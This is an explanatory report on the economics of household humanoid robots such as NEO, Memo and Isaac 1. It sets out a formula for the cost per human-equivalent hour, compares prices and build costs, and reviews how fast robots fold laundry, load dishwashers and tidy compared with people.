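# Household humanoid robots: what they cost, how fast they work, and what would make them economic

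## What decides whether a household robot is worth its cost?

A household humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, and does chores in an ordinary home, such as folding laundry, loading a dishwasher or picking up toys. Some stand on legs and others on a wheeled base. A general-purpose home robot is any robot that does many different chores, whether or not it looks human. The term excludes robot vacuums and lawnmowers, which each do a single job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, puts the market for these single-purpose robots at $10 billion. The humanoid market is much smaller and mostly industrial. The bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nine in ten of them in settings such as factories and warehouses (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, August 2026).

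Households can now order a humanoid, sign up to rent one by the month or, in San Francisco, apply to book one by the hour. Whether any of these is a good deal depends on the robot's cost per hour and how much acceptable housework it does in that time.

### The machines and the people behind them

NEO, a robot that the company 1X launched in October 2025, walks on two legs, weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes its hands as having 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for the joints to move. A human hand has roughly 20 to 27, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Most robots have simpler hands, and many have a jaw gripper instead of hands, with two opposing fingers that close on an object.

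eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* describes a robot from the company Sunday with a wheeled base and a telescoping column, which lets its arms reach from the floor to 2.1 metres. Wheels make the robot stable but prevent it from climbing stairs. Some robots with legs can't climb them either. The cleaning company Tau Robotics sends out legged humanoids, and its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that they cannot yet climb a staircase.

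The software in many of these robots is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one that takes in pictures from three cameras, the current positions of the joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". The model first writes the next small step in words, for instance picking up the cup, and then issues joint and gripper commands 50 times a second. The robot in the experiments had two arms with jaw grippers on a fixed mount, and no head or legs.

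When the software can't handle a task, a person elsewhere can see through the robot's cameras and direct its movements. This is called teleoperation, and the operator's wages add to the cost of the work. The amount of help varies widely. Tau assigns one trained operator, wearing virtual-reality goggles, to each robot for the whole visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. NEO's maker promises basic chores without help and lets the owner schedule a remote "1X Expert" for tasks the robot has not learned. Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot on a stationary base, falls between the two, with a teleoperator who steps in to neaten the last stage of the fold, according to New Atlas. Promotional videos are a poor guide to how much help a robot needs. When Tesla's humanoid Optimus caught a tennis ball on film in 2024, a technician was guiding it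 off-screen, according to Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers*.

### Owned robots and hourly robots

A household can buy the robot outright ($20,000 for NEO), subscribe to it ($499 a month), or pay for a visit. Tau launched visits in late July 2026 at $30 an hour. In December it still charged that price and accepted only selected applicants, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

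Here, "owned robot" includes one on a monthly subscription, because a household that buys or subscribes pays the same however much the robot works. With a robot hired by the hour, the customer pays only for the time it works, including time spent on failed attempts.

### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A robot and a cleaner do different amounts of housework in an hour, so comparing their hourly prices directly is misleading. A fairer unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of housework a person would do in one hour.

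The first step is to calculate the robot's hourly cost, which has three parts. The first is A/H, where A is the annual fixed cost and H is the number of hours the robot works in a year. For a purchase, A is the price spread over the years of service, plus repairs and insurance; for a subscription, it is twelve monthly payments. The second part is e, the running cost per robot hour, which is mainly electricity. The third is the cost of the operator, w·m, where w is the operator's hourly pay and m is the operator hours per robot hour. The value of m is 1 at Tau and 0 for a robot that works entirely by itself, and it would be 0.1 if one person could look after ten robots.

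The second step is the amount of work that comes out of the hour. The speed ratio, s, is the time a person needs for a chore divided by the time the robot needs, so 0.25 means that the robot takes four times as long. Rivière and Denain put robots at typically three to ten times slower than people, a speed ratio between about 0.33 and 0.1. Some of the work will be bad or unfinished, and q is the share that meets an acceptable standard. (Where an operator helps, q includes the work the operator rescued, because w·m has already paid for the rescue.) One robot hour therefore yields s·q human-equivalent hours, and the cost of each is

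c = (A/H + e + w·m) / (s·q)

A hypothetical robot that costs $20,000, lasts four years and needs $1,000 of repairs a year has an annual cost of $6,000. It works 1,000 hours a year (a little under three hours a day), uses 10 cents of electricity an hour and has no operator. Its speed ratio is 0.25, and 90% of its work is good enough. Each hour of operation costs $6.00 + $0.10 = $6.10 and produces 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 human-equivalent hours, or 13.5 minutes of a person's work. The cost per human-equivalent hour is therefore $6.10 ÷ 0.225, or about $27.

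The same robot comes out very differently when one assumption changes:

| Change to the invented example | Cost of one robot hour | Human-equivalent hours per robot hour | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.10 | 0.225 | $27 |
| Works 500 hours a year | $12.10 | 0.225 | $54 |
| Only 60% of work is acceptable | $6.10 | 0.15 | $41 |
| Speed ratio rises to 0.5 | $6.10 | 0.45 | $14 |
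| Operator at $20 an hour, 6 minutes in each hour | $8.10 | 0.225 | $36 |
| Operator at $20 an hour, all the time | $26.10 | 0.225 | $116 |

The denominator, s·q, is a form of throughput, the amount of acceptable work finished per hour of operation. Researchers at Physical Intelligence likewise count successful task completions per hour, on the grounds that this combines speed and success in one practical number. The two are hard to separate anyway when a task has a time limit. In the company's laundry test, the robot had to fold and stack a T-shirt or pair of shorts within 200 seconds, so a good fold that took longer counted as a failure.

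A success rate alone can overstate how useful a robot is. Sunday reported in July 2026 that its model folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes and other settings it had not seen before. That is an excellent q for folding, but it doesn't establish s, and folding is only part of doing the laundry. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University argued in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot yet reliably manages the whole sequence, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to drying, folding and ironing them. If the job has six steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and one failure spoils the load, only about 74% of loads come out right.

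H depends on utilisation, the share of available hours in which the robot does useful work. Batteries limit utilisation, since McKinsey says most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, with NEO at the top of that range. In a home, though, the tighter limit may be the supply of chores, because a household runs out of work sooner than a factory does.

### When slowness is expensive

That limit matters for the table row with the doubled speed ratio. The cost halves there only because the robot still works 1,000 hours and so does twice as much housework. In a home with no more housework to do, the faster robot would finish early and stand idle, and the family would pay almost the same each year.

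To allow for this, hold the housework fixed instead of the robot's hours. Let D be the human-equivalent hours of chores that the household has for the robot each year. The robot then has to run for H = D/(s·q) hours, and putting that into the formula gives

c = A/D + (e + w·m) / (s·q)

The fixed cost no longer depends on the robot's speed. In the invented example, D is 225 hours, and the fixed cost per human-equivalent hour is $26.67 however fast the robot moves. Electricity adds 44 cents, for a total of $27.11. If the robot were half as fast, taking eight times as long as a person, electricity would double to 89 cents and the total would rise to $27.56. The robot would also run for five and a half hours a day instead of just under three.

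Rivière and Denain are right, for this kind of robot, that one working while its owner is away "could be five times slower without losing its value". But the length of the day limits how slow it can be. If the hypothetical robot has eight hours a day to itself, it can be nearly twelve times slower than a person and still finish all the work. At twenty times slower, it finishes only 131 of the 225 hours of work, leaving the rest to the family, and the cost rises to about $48. Any recharging also has to fit within the eight hours. The timing of those hours matters too, because dinner dishes are of little use if they aren't clean until the following afternoon.

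This calculation assumes that the robot ages by the calendar, but its motors and finger joints may well wear out with hours of use. If half of the invented robot's fixed cost is moved into e, each hour of work uses up $3 of machine. The cost at the original speed is still $27, but halving the speed now raises it to $41. The first NEOs are due in homes only in 2026, so nobody has observed one through a full working life, and how much slowness adds to an owner's costs remains partly a guess.

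With an operator, slowness always adds cost, because every extra minute the robot takes is another minute of pay. The term w·m/(s·q) does not shrink with D. At a speed ratio of 0.25, a full-time operator on $20 an hour adds $89 to each human-equivalent hour, and at half that speed, $178. A cleaner on the same pay would do the hour's work in person for $20. One operator per robot can therefore save money only if the remote wage is far lower than the local one, or if something besides the cleaning covers part of the cost. For Tau, the video from customers' homes plainly matters too. KTVU quotes the company's website describing it as "the training data", from which Tau hopes to build a robot that needs no operator.

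The same calculation applies to customers who pay by the hour, even when no operator is involved, with the price of the visit as the whole numerator. At $30 per robot hour, a machine with the hypothetical throughput of 0.225 would cost $133 per human-equivalent hour. Maxam reports that Tau usually sends two robots, and if the $30 covers both, the cost falls to about $67. Tau also limited its early sessions to an hour, in which two robots at a quarter of human speed would do at most what a person cleans in half an hour.

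A flat fee moves the risk of a slow robot from the customer to the seller. Gatsby, another San Francisco company, charges $150 for a visit, and its robot spent about three hours in its first paying customer's apartment, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. If the robot had taken six hours, the customer would still have paid $150, and Gatsby would have had about three fewer hours to use the robot elsewhere.

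### Costs with no term in the formula

The largest omission is the owner's time. Someone has to clear the floor, explain where things go, and refold any shirts the robot folded badly. Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the full visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Like an operator's wage, the time spent attending the robot grows with the hours it works, so a slower robot takes up more of it, although a person who can read or work in the next room loses only part of each hour. If owners feel obliged to watch a robot they have bought, it in effect has an hourly cost too.

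The formula counts a broken wine glass the same as an unfolded sock, as work that did not meet the standard, so the cost of breakages has to be added separately. Small losses are easy to include. Breaking a $10 glass every 50 hours adds 20 cents to each robot hour, or about 90 cents to each human-equivalent hour in the invented example. 1X has given NEO's hands touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautions that good hands still need reliable autonomy. Injuries are harder to price. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash as they try to get up, and that nobody would want one near a child. A family that takes this advice can run the robot only when the children are out, which reduces the hours of use that make a slow robot affordable.

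A robot's worth also depends on how long people have to wait for it, which matters more for some chores than others. Towels can take all afternoon, but breakfast is needed sooner. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that in a trial in Wuhan, the wheeled humanoid SeeLight S1 took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat some chicken and serve the meal. For someone with a train to catch, all of that time matters.

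## What do household robots cost to buy and to make today?

In late 2026, general-purpose home robots are advertised at prices from $1,688 to about $20,000. Most are still on preorder. Those a household can get now are mostly research robots, which do no chores when they arrive.

### Prices and delivery

*What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a guide updated on 30 November, lists makers' prices before tax, shipping and import duty. *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the price of Isaac 1, a wheeled robot from the company behind the laundry folder Isaac 0. The cheapest machine is the Nori A3, which *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes as taught by its owner.

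Other figures are only targets. Tesla wants to sell Optimus for less than $20,000, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*, and the robot directory Humanoid.Guide reports that the company Sunday is targeting less than $10,000 for Memo. The New York startup Tuesday Labs projects $20,000 for its two-legged Voxel but still has to redesign much of the hardware, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

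| Robot | Price | Source and date of price | Status | Hands and chores on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (legs) | $20,000, or $499 a month | Modern Robotics & A.I., November 2026 | Preorder; no confirmed delivery to a customer | Fingered hands; basic chores alone, remote help with the rest |
| Isaac 1 (wheels) | $7,999, or $449 a month | PYMNTS, July 2026 | Preorder | No fingers; maker promises laundry folding and tidying |
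| Memo (wheels) | Under $10,000 (target) | Humanoid.Guide, undated | Trial in 20 homes; not for sale | Folded laundry in the trial |
| Unitree R1 Air, G1 and H2 (legs) | $4,900, $13,500 and $29,900 | Modern Robotics & A.I., November 2026 | On sale | No dexterous hands on the basic R1 and G1; no chores |
| Figure 03 (legs) | None published | Modern Robotics & A.I., November 2026 | Business partners only | Touch-sensing hands; unreliable in unfamiliar homes |
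| Optimus (legs) | Under $20,000 (target) | eWeek, 2026 | Early production; no outside deliveries | Hand design unfinished |
| UniX Panther | None confirmed | – | Maker reports tests in real homes | Maker reports bed-making, breakfast and cleaning |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Ghoshal, August 2026 | Second batch of 100 planned for autumn | Owner has to teach it |
| Voxel (legs) | $20,000 (projected) | *Media Monitor*, October 2026 | Deposits; deliveries in 2028 or later | Simple grippers; fetching and plant-watering planned |

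1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025 and received 10,000 in five days, enough to fill its planned production for a year, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026). But 1X requires only a refundable $200 deposit, according to its *NEO* order page. Deposits on 10,000 robots come to $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer completes the purchase, so the orders show a lot of interest but rather little commitment.

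1X announced full-scale production of its NEO robot in Hayward, California, in April 2026 and sent the first robots to its own staff to test at home. It told customers that some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. By the end of November 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed no confirmed customer deliveries.

1X had made 17,000 motors in Hayward by April, which gives a rough idea of how many NEOs it could have built by then. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom, 44 of them in the hands. If each degree of freedom needs a motor, 17,000 motors are enough for about 230 robots. If the 17,000 doesn't include hand motors, they are enough for about 550. Some of the motors presumably went into testing.

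Buyers also can't be sure how much NEO will do without its remote experts. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in 2025, it did every task under remote control (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X has since improved the hardware. The hands it showed in July have 25 degrees of freedom each, counting three in the wrist, and can sense a grape slipping and support it from below instead of squeezing harder (钟, 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*). However, engineers had programmed some of the demonstration in advance or controlled it remotely.

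Memo has got further into ordinary homes. In autumn 2026 Sunday placed it with 20 families from a waiting list, where it did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 items of clothing over several weeks, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. It needed no extra training for each new home. This is still a trial, though, and Sunday won't sell the robot until it is over.

The Chinese company UniX AI announced in April 2026 that its Panther robot had woken people up, made beds, prepared breakfast and cleaned in real, unmodified homes. In a release carried by Kosmo, UniX says it has delivered more than 100 robots a month since 2025. The release also mentions hotels and other service businesses, so the delivery figure doesn't show how many households, if any, have a Panther.

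Figure's robots are available only to business partners, perhaps because they still fail at many household tasks. In September 2026, the company's Helix 2.5 software completed 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. It succeeded in 67% of attempts to make a bed but only 40% of attempts to tidy toys.

A family that wants Tesla's Optimus will probably have to wait until at least 2028, even though Tesla has a production line. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that customer shipments could start in 2027. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that they would start around the end of that year, and that the first customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work.

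### Why a $4,900 humanoid is not a cheap housekeeper

Unitree's R1 Air costs about a quarter as much as NEO and is already on sale. It can walk across a kitchen, but it can't pick up a plate because it has no working fingers or gripper.

To make the robot useful, the owner would have to add hands, connect them to its controls and train software to use them on household objects. The owner would then have to test it on difficult items such as wet glasses and fitted sheets. Research laboratories buy humanoids partly to do this kind of work, but most families don't want to do it. In the cost formula, a robot that completes no acceptable housework has a q of zero, so each human-equivalent hour is infinitely expensive however little the robot cost.

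Human-like fingers aren't essential. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes Isaac 1 as a wheeled, fingerless robot that folds laundry and tidies up, and Physical Intelligence used jaw grippers in its laundry tests. But the basic Unitree models have no way to hold objects and no software trained to handle them.

The $1,688 Nori A3 is cheap for a different reason. It is meant to learn chores, but the buyer has to teach it. Fifty hours of teaching, valued at $20 an hour, would add $1,000 to the cost, though a hobbyist who enjoys the teaching may not count that time as a cost.

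Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, mentions a move by the US Federal Communications Commission to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds. If such a ban holds, American households will have little chance of buying a Chinese robot for $4,900.

### What the maker pays

A robot's list price can be well above or below what it costs to make. The build cost covers the parts and assembly of one robot. The maker's full cost also includes research, training data, sales, customer support and administration.

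Sunday, which is unusually open about its build cost, says one Memo costs about $20,000 to make by hand with custom components. It expects large-scale manufacturing to cut that by at least half. Sunday hopes to charge less than $10,000, so if the build cost fell only to $10,000, it would lose money on every robot even before paying for support or research. To avoid that, it needs a larger cut or income from something besides the sale.

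The bank William Blair gives a much higher figure for humanoids in general, $100,000 per unit now and $20,000 to $30,000 at scale. It calls the $100,000 both a unit cost and a price tag, so the amount may include some profit. Edwards, a co-founder of the warehouse robotics company Plus One Robotics, reports that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars. These estimates vary widely partly because the machines are very different. Memo rolls slowly around a house, while the bank focuses mainly on robots for warehouses and factories.

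1X doesn't say what a NEO costs to build. If the cost were near William Blair's $100,000, the company would lose about $80,000 on each sale, or $800 million on the first 10,000. If it were near Memo's $20,000, 1X would roughly recover its build cost and nothing else. I expect the actual cost is between those figures, but NEO's price alone isn't enough to confirm that, because a well-funded startup may accept early losses to get its robots into homes.

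### Agility's accounts as a check on prices

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a legged robot that moves plastic boxes in warehouses. The company had to disclose its finances before it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, and those documents are a better guide to what a working humanoid sells for than most launch announcements. They put the purchase price of a Digit at about $200,000, ten times NEO's.

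Agility also rents robots out as a service. Its largest order covers 1,000 of the new Digit 5 for three years and is worth more than $300 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That is more than $100,000 per robot per year. Management's illustrative figure of $500,000 in revenue per robot over five years also works out to $100,000 a year. A year of NEO costs much less, at $5,988, but Digit can work several shifts a day for a business, so its customers can spread the fee over far more hours than a family could.

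The $100,000 is not quite a market price, because the whole order comes from one customer with ties to Agility and depends on the robot meeting agreed milestones. The customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares. Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s, and in the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and took in $174,362. GXO, the logistics company with the best-documented Digit site, has yet to earn a return on its humanoids.

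Agility spent about $80 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. It had revenue of $1.78 million and spent $4.47 million on the goods and services it sold, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026). It spent another $91.6 million on research and development and $45.8 million on sales and administration.

Most of that spending would not double if Agility made twice as many robots. One year of research, sales and administration comes to about $1.4 million per robot if spread over 100 robots. If spread over 10,000, the yearly capacity of Agility's Oregon factory, it comes to about $14,000 per robot, which is still most of the price of a NEO.

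### Where the money goes in the machine

William Blair estimates that actuators and joints account for more than half of the build cost. An actuator moves a joint, and usually combines an electric motor, a position sensor, control electronics and gears that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. Some actuators use a screw instead of gears to turn rotation into a straight push. At the bank's current estimate of $100,000 per robot, these parts cost more than $50,000. If they kept the same share at scale, they would still cost at least $10,000 to $15,000.

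A home robot with fingers needs many actuators. Suppose that 1X's NEO cost its full $20,000 price to build and that half went on actuators. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom, so 1X could spend about $133 on each. The same assumptions allow about $480 for each of the 31 degrees of freedom in Unitree's H2, which sells for $29,900. Finger motors can be much smaller than leg motors, but $133 is still a tight budget for a motor, its electronics and whatever connects it to the joint.

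1X tries to meet that budget by making its own motors, starting from spools of copper. Tendon-like cords carry the motors' pull to the joints, which avoids some conventional gearing. Tesla uses custom gears in Optimus, and one of its engineers said in October that their reliability was still a concern. Motors also need strong neodymium magnets, which William Blair lists among the main inputs. The bank warns that many key materials come from abroad.

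NEO's hands account for 44 of its 75 degrees of freedom, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the hand the main remaining problem in Optimus's design. The fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. Voxel has a gripper with one degree of freedom on each arm, so it needs only two actuators for its grippers, compared with 44 for NEO's hands. This saves a great deal of money and rules out some chores, but Voxel can evidently still fold laundry.

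The sensors, battery and computer are hard to price. NEO has two 8.85-megapixel cameras, four microphones, motion sensors along its limbs and touch sensors in its hands. Its battery stores 842 watt-hours. Even at a deliberately high assumption of $500 per kilowatt-hour, a pack of that size would cost about $420, or 2% of the robot's price. 1X makes most of NEO itself, but the computer is a Jetson Thor from the chipmaker Nvidia, so its cost depends on Nvidia's price.

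Chinese makers charge much less for full-sized humanoids. Unitree's H2 costs $29,900 and AgiBot's A2 Lite costs $44,560, while Digit costs about $200,000. eWeek attributes part of China's strength to state subsidies and a deep domestic supply chain. But Chinese parts alone would save less than the gap in list prices, because the robots also differ. Edwards notes that the cheaper Chinese models can do less than premium ones, and Digit's price reflects years of work on a particular warehouse job.

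### After the purchase

Subscription payments add up to the purchase price after 40 months for NEO and 18 months for Isaac 1. Renting is cheaper if the robot breaks down or becomes obsolete before then. Renters can also cancel sooner, but 1X requires a six-month commitment, so renting a NEO costs at least $2,994.

Buying pays off only if the robot lasts, and there is little evidence on how long it will. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives at 2 million cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, and offers to replace them within a day. NEO's specification doesn't list a price for the replacement.

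The chore determines how long 2 million cycles last. A finger that closes every five seconds makes 720 movements an hour and reaches the limit after about 2,800 hours, which is less than three years for the hypothetical robot that works 1,000 hours a year. At one movement every ten seconds, the drive would last five and a half years. Heavy lifting could wear out other joints sooner, since a shoulder that reached peak load 50 times an hour would use up its 100,000 cycles in two years.

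The Robot Report says that 1X's laboratories have stress-tested the hardware for more than 20 million cycles. If a single drive had run all of them, it would have run for ten times its rated life. If they were spread evenly over all the drives in one robot, each drive would have run about 270,000 cycles, or 13% of its rated life. The total is weak evidence of how long a NEO will last unless we also know how many parts were tested and how many failed.

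Sunday reported no hardware failures during Memo's trial, but the trial covered only 121 folding jobs, or about six per home. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 40 jobs. At that rate, a family that folded laundry three times a week would face a breakdown about every three months.

Industrial robots have run for longer. Agility reports that its robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published the hours per robot or the share of time the robots were available for work. The total could come from many robots that each ran briefly or from a few that lasted for years. Musk told investors in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use.

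Battery replacement should be a smaller expense. NEO runs for four hours on a charge, so 1,000 hours of work a year takes 250 full charges. A pack that lasted 1,000 charges would need replacing after four years. At the assumed price of $420, that would add about $105 a year, plus labour.

The robot's working life matters far more. In the previous section's invented example, a robot that lasted four years and needed $1,000 of repairs a year cost $27 per human-equivalent hour. That cost would be $49 if the robot lasted two years and about $20 if it lasted six.

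An owner also depends on the maker staying in business, because the maker supplies spare parts, software updates and remote help. Before its merger, Agility warned that it might not have enough cash to operate for another year. It then raised about $465 million by going public. A household that pays $20,000 for a NEO takes the risk that 1X will go out of business, whereas a subscriber can stop paying.

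## How fast do robots do laundry, dishes and tidying compared with people?

Most home robots take several times as long as a person. In the best-documented folding test, Sunday's Memo took a little over two minutes per garment, compared with perhaps 20 seconds for a person. Robots load dishwashers at anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of human speed, depending on the robot and the dishes. Tidying and bed-making speeds are harder to quantify because the evidence is mostly video.

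### What Epoch AI found in February 2026

Rivière and Denain's review for Epoch AI compares robots with people at industrial work, housework and navigation. For each task, it assesses reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to handle places and objects that were not in the robot's training. They chose tasks that have economic value, need skills useful elsewhere and have enough public evidence to judge. They then looked for the robot that did each task best, whatever its shape, and excluded robots that follow a fixed script or need a remote operator. The best robot for folding laundry may therefore be a different machine from the best one for loading a dishwasher, but a family would buy only one robot.

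The six household chores are cooking simple meals, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. In surveys, consumers ask most for laundry folding and kitchen cleaning. The reviewers added the others to cover a wider range of skills, such as using tools, carrying things between rooms and working under time pressure. A laundry robot could take up to ten times as long as an average person and still pass, and its folds only had to satisfy an average person. Shirts that needed unbuttoning first didn't count as basic laundry.

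Rivière and Denain graded each chore on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". Folding and tidying reached the middle step, "validated in lab". Kitchen cleaning, plant watering and trash were one step lower, and cooking was at the bottom because robots had shown only fragments of it. One cooking robot, Zippy, works with ingredients that people have already peeled and cut. No household chore reached the fourth step, pilot deployment, although robots were already delivering meals in several cities. The grade for folding now looks out of date, because Memo's trial in 20 homes this autumn fits the review's definition of a pilot as a real-world deployment of limited scope.

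Household robots take two to ten times as long as people to do chores, according to the review. One robot took 2.5 times as long as a person to make a sandwich, and another took about ten times as long to carry out a bag of trash. Some of the review's examples fall outside that range. Figure's humanoid was only about 40% slower than a person at a dishwasher task, while a Physical Intelligence robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

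Reliability depended heavily on the objects. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot that folded only napkins had a 99.4% success rate over 24 hours without human help. In bedrooms, Physical Intelligence's robot often needed more than one try to put something away, and Galaxea's R1 Lite followed 78% of its bed-making instructions correctly in a controlled room.

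Rivière and Denain consider transfer to unfamiliar homes and objects the main obstacle, and warn that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." They found good evidence of it for only two of the six chores, folding laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's software folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. For tidying, the company trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. Neither result covers an unfamiliar washing machine or a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

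The review puts the prices of household robots between $13,500 for the Unitree G1, which watered plants, and $130,000 for Figure's humanoid. The reviewers expect a large market, even at about $20,000, for a robot that folds laundry and cleans by itself with more than 90% reliability. They compare this with a professional cleaner at $175 a visit. Weekly visits cost $9,100 a year, so a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in a little over two years if it replaced the whole visit. However, the review found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen.

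### Folding

Sunday published its folding results for Memo in July 2026, five months after the review. The median time over 778 successful folds was 2 minutes 13 seconds, according to Humanoid.Guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). Memo worked autonomously in homes that were new to it. Sunday chose the homes and did the measuring, but it made the test fairly hard. Some garments started inside out or on the floor, and testers knocked clothes to the ground mid-fold.

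Humanoid.Guide doesn't say how long a person would take to fold the same clothes. A reasonable estimate for an unhurried person is 20 seconds per garment, including picking it up and shaking it out, which makes Memo's speed ratio 0.15. The ratio would be 0.08 against someone who folds carelessly in 10 seconds and 0.23 against someone who takes 30 seconds. In all three cases, Memo takes at least four times as long as a person.

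The nine garment types in the test were all tops, trousers, leggings or shorts, and four in ten attempts involved T-shirts. The test included no socks to pair and no fitted sheets, both of which would probably change the average. eWeek reports that Memo can fold socks but doesn't give the time per pair.

DYNA's shirt-folding robot is somewhat faster, folding roughly 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, according to Rivière and Denain's review. That gives a speed ratio of 0.22, using the same estimate of 20 seconds per shirt for a person. The review also puts towel folding by Figure and Physical Intelligence at about a fifth of human speed, and jeans at a tenth or less.

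DYNA's napkin-folding result shows why a speed ratio should be reported with the human time it is based on. The robot folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds, which is roughly 60% of human speed according to the review. At that ratio, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which is very slow for a plain square of cloth. Perhaps the fold was elaborate, or the human figure allowed for breaks. Either way, it would be a mistake to use the 60% figure to estimate how long a robot would take in a home.

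Robots in industrial laundries do get close to human speed. Gobano Robotics, a French startup, reports that its towel-folding machine worked an 18-hour shift at 68% of a human worker's throughput (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). But the machine only picks white towels from a heap and folds them, whereas a family's basket might hold both a baby's vest and a pair of jeans.

LG's household robot CLOiD did worse at the consumer electronics show CES in January 2026. Tom's Guide's *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026* reports that it took a minute to fold one towel, which still came out crooked. A staff member had straightened a towel for it earlier. Mastercard timed CLOiD at about 30 seconds per towel at the same show. A person might need 10 seconds, which would put the speed ratio between 0.17 and 0.33, before allowing for the staff member's help.

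Most makers of household robots at the show claimed that their machines could do laundry, so the technology site The Verge sent its smart-home reviewer, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, to test the claim there. The Verge's *We tried to get humanoid robots to do the laundry* (2026) divides the chore into collecting, sorting, loading, unloading, folding and carrying. The companies mostly demonstrated loading and folding. The same day, Jupiter, a 170-pound humanoid from the startup Zeroth, stopped working and fell face first onto Tuohy while The Verge was filming it, according to Gizmodo.

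### Dishes

The best-known timings of a home humanoid come from October 2025, when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's NEO in her video *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*, which covers dishes, kitchen cleaning and laundry. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, two minutes to fold a sweater and over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. It nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, Stern wrote in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025).

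An operator controlled NEO remotely throughout, so these times measure the robot's body and its remote controls, not how fast its software would be. Stern's trial also has no human baseline. A person working at an easy pace takes about 30 seconds to put three dishes in a dishwasher and close the door, so NEO's speed ratio is 0.1. A human time of 20 seconds for the sweater gives a ratio of 0.17, about the same as Memo achieved nine months later without an operator.

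People still use these figures, although they are more than a year old and 1X has since redesigned NEO's hands. Asplund's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* gives two minutes for a sweater and five for three dishes as NEO's "current speeds", and DeGeurin's December 2026 article cites Stern's trial when it describes NEO as remotely controlled. A new timing of NEO working by itself would be far more useful to anyone who has paid a deposit.

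In the demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, Figure's humanoid loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash at about 0.6 times a person's speed. It handled glasses, bowls and plates but no forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Small cutlery is fiddly even for people, so leaving it out makes the robot look faster. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots from SkildAI and Sunday were at least four times slower than a person, though Sunday's did handle cutlery.

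Clearing a table takes longer because the robot also has to walk or roll back and forth. eWeek describes a demonstration in which Memo did this job autonomously, travelling more than 130 feet and handling 21 objects in 33 interactions, but doesn't report how long it took. At 3 feet per second and 4 seconds per interaction, a person would spend about 45 seconds walking and a little over two minutes handling the objects, or roughly three minutes in all. If Memo was at least four times slower here too, it took 12 minutes or more.

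### Tidying and beds

Physical Intelligence has the strongest tidying results in the Epoch review. Its robot put clothes in a laundry basket, returned objects to their places and made beds, including in unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain describe the demonstrations as slow, with footage often sped up as much as tenfold, but don't say how much slower the robot is than a person.

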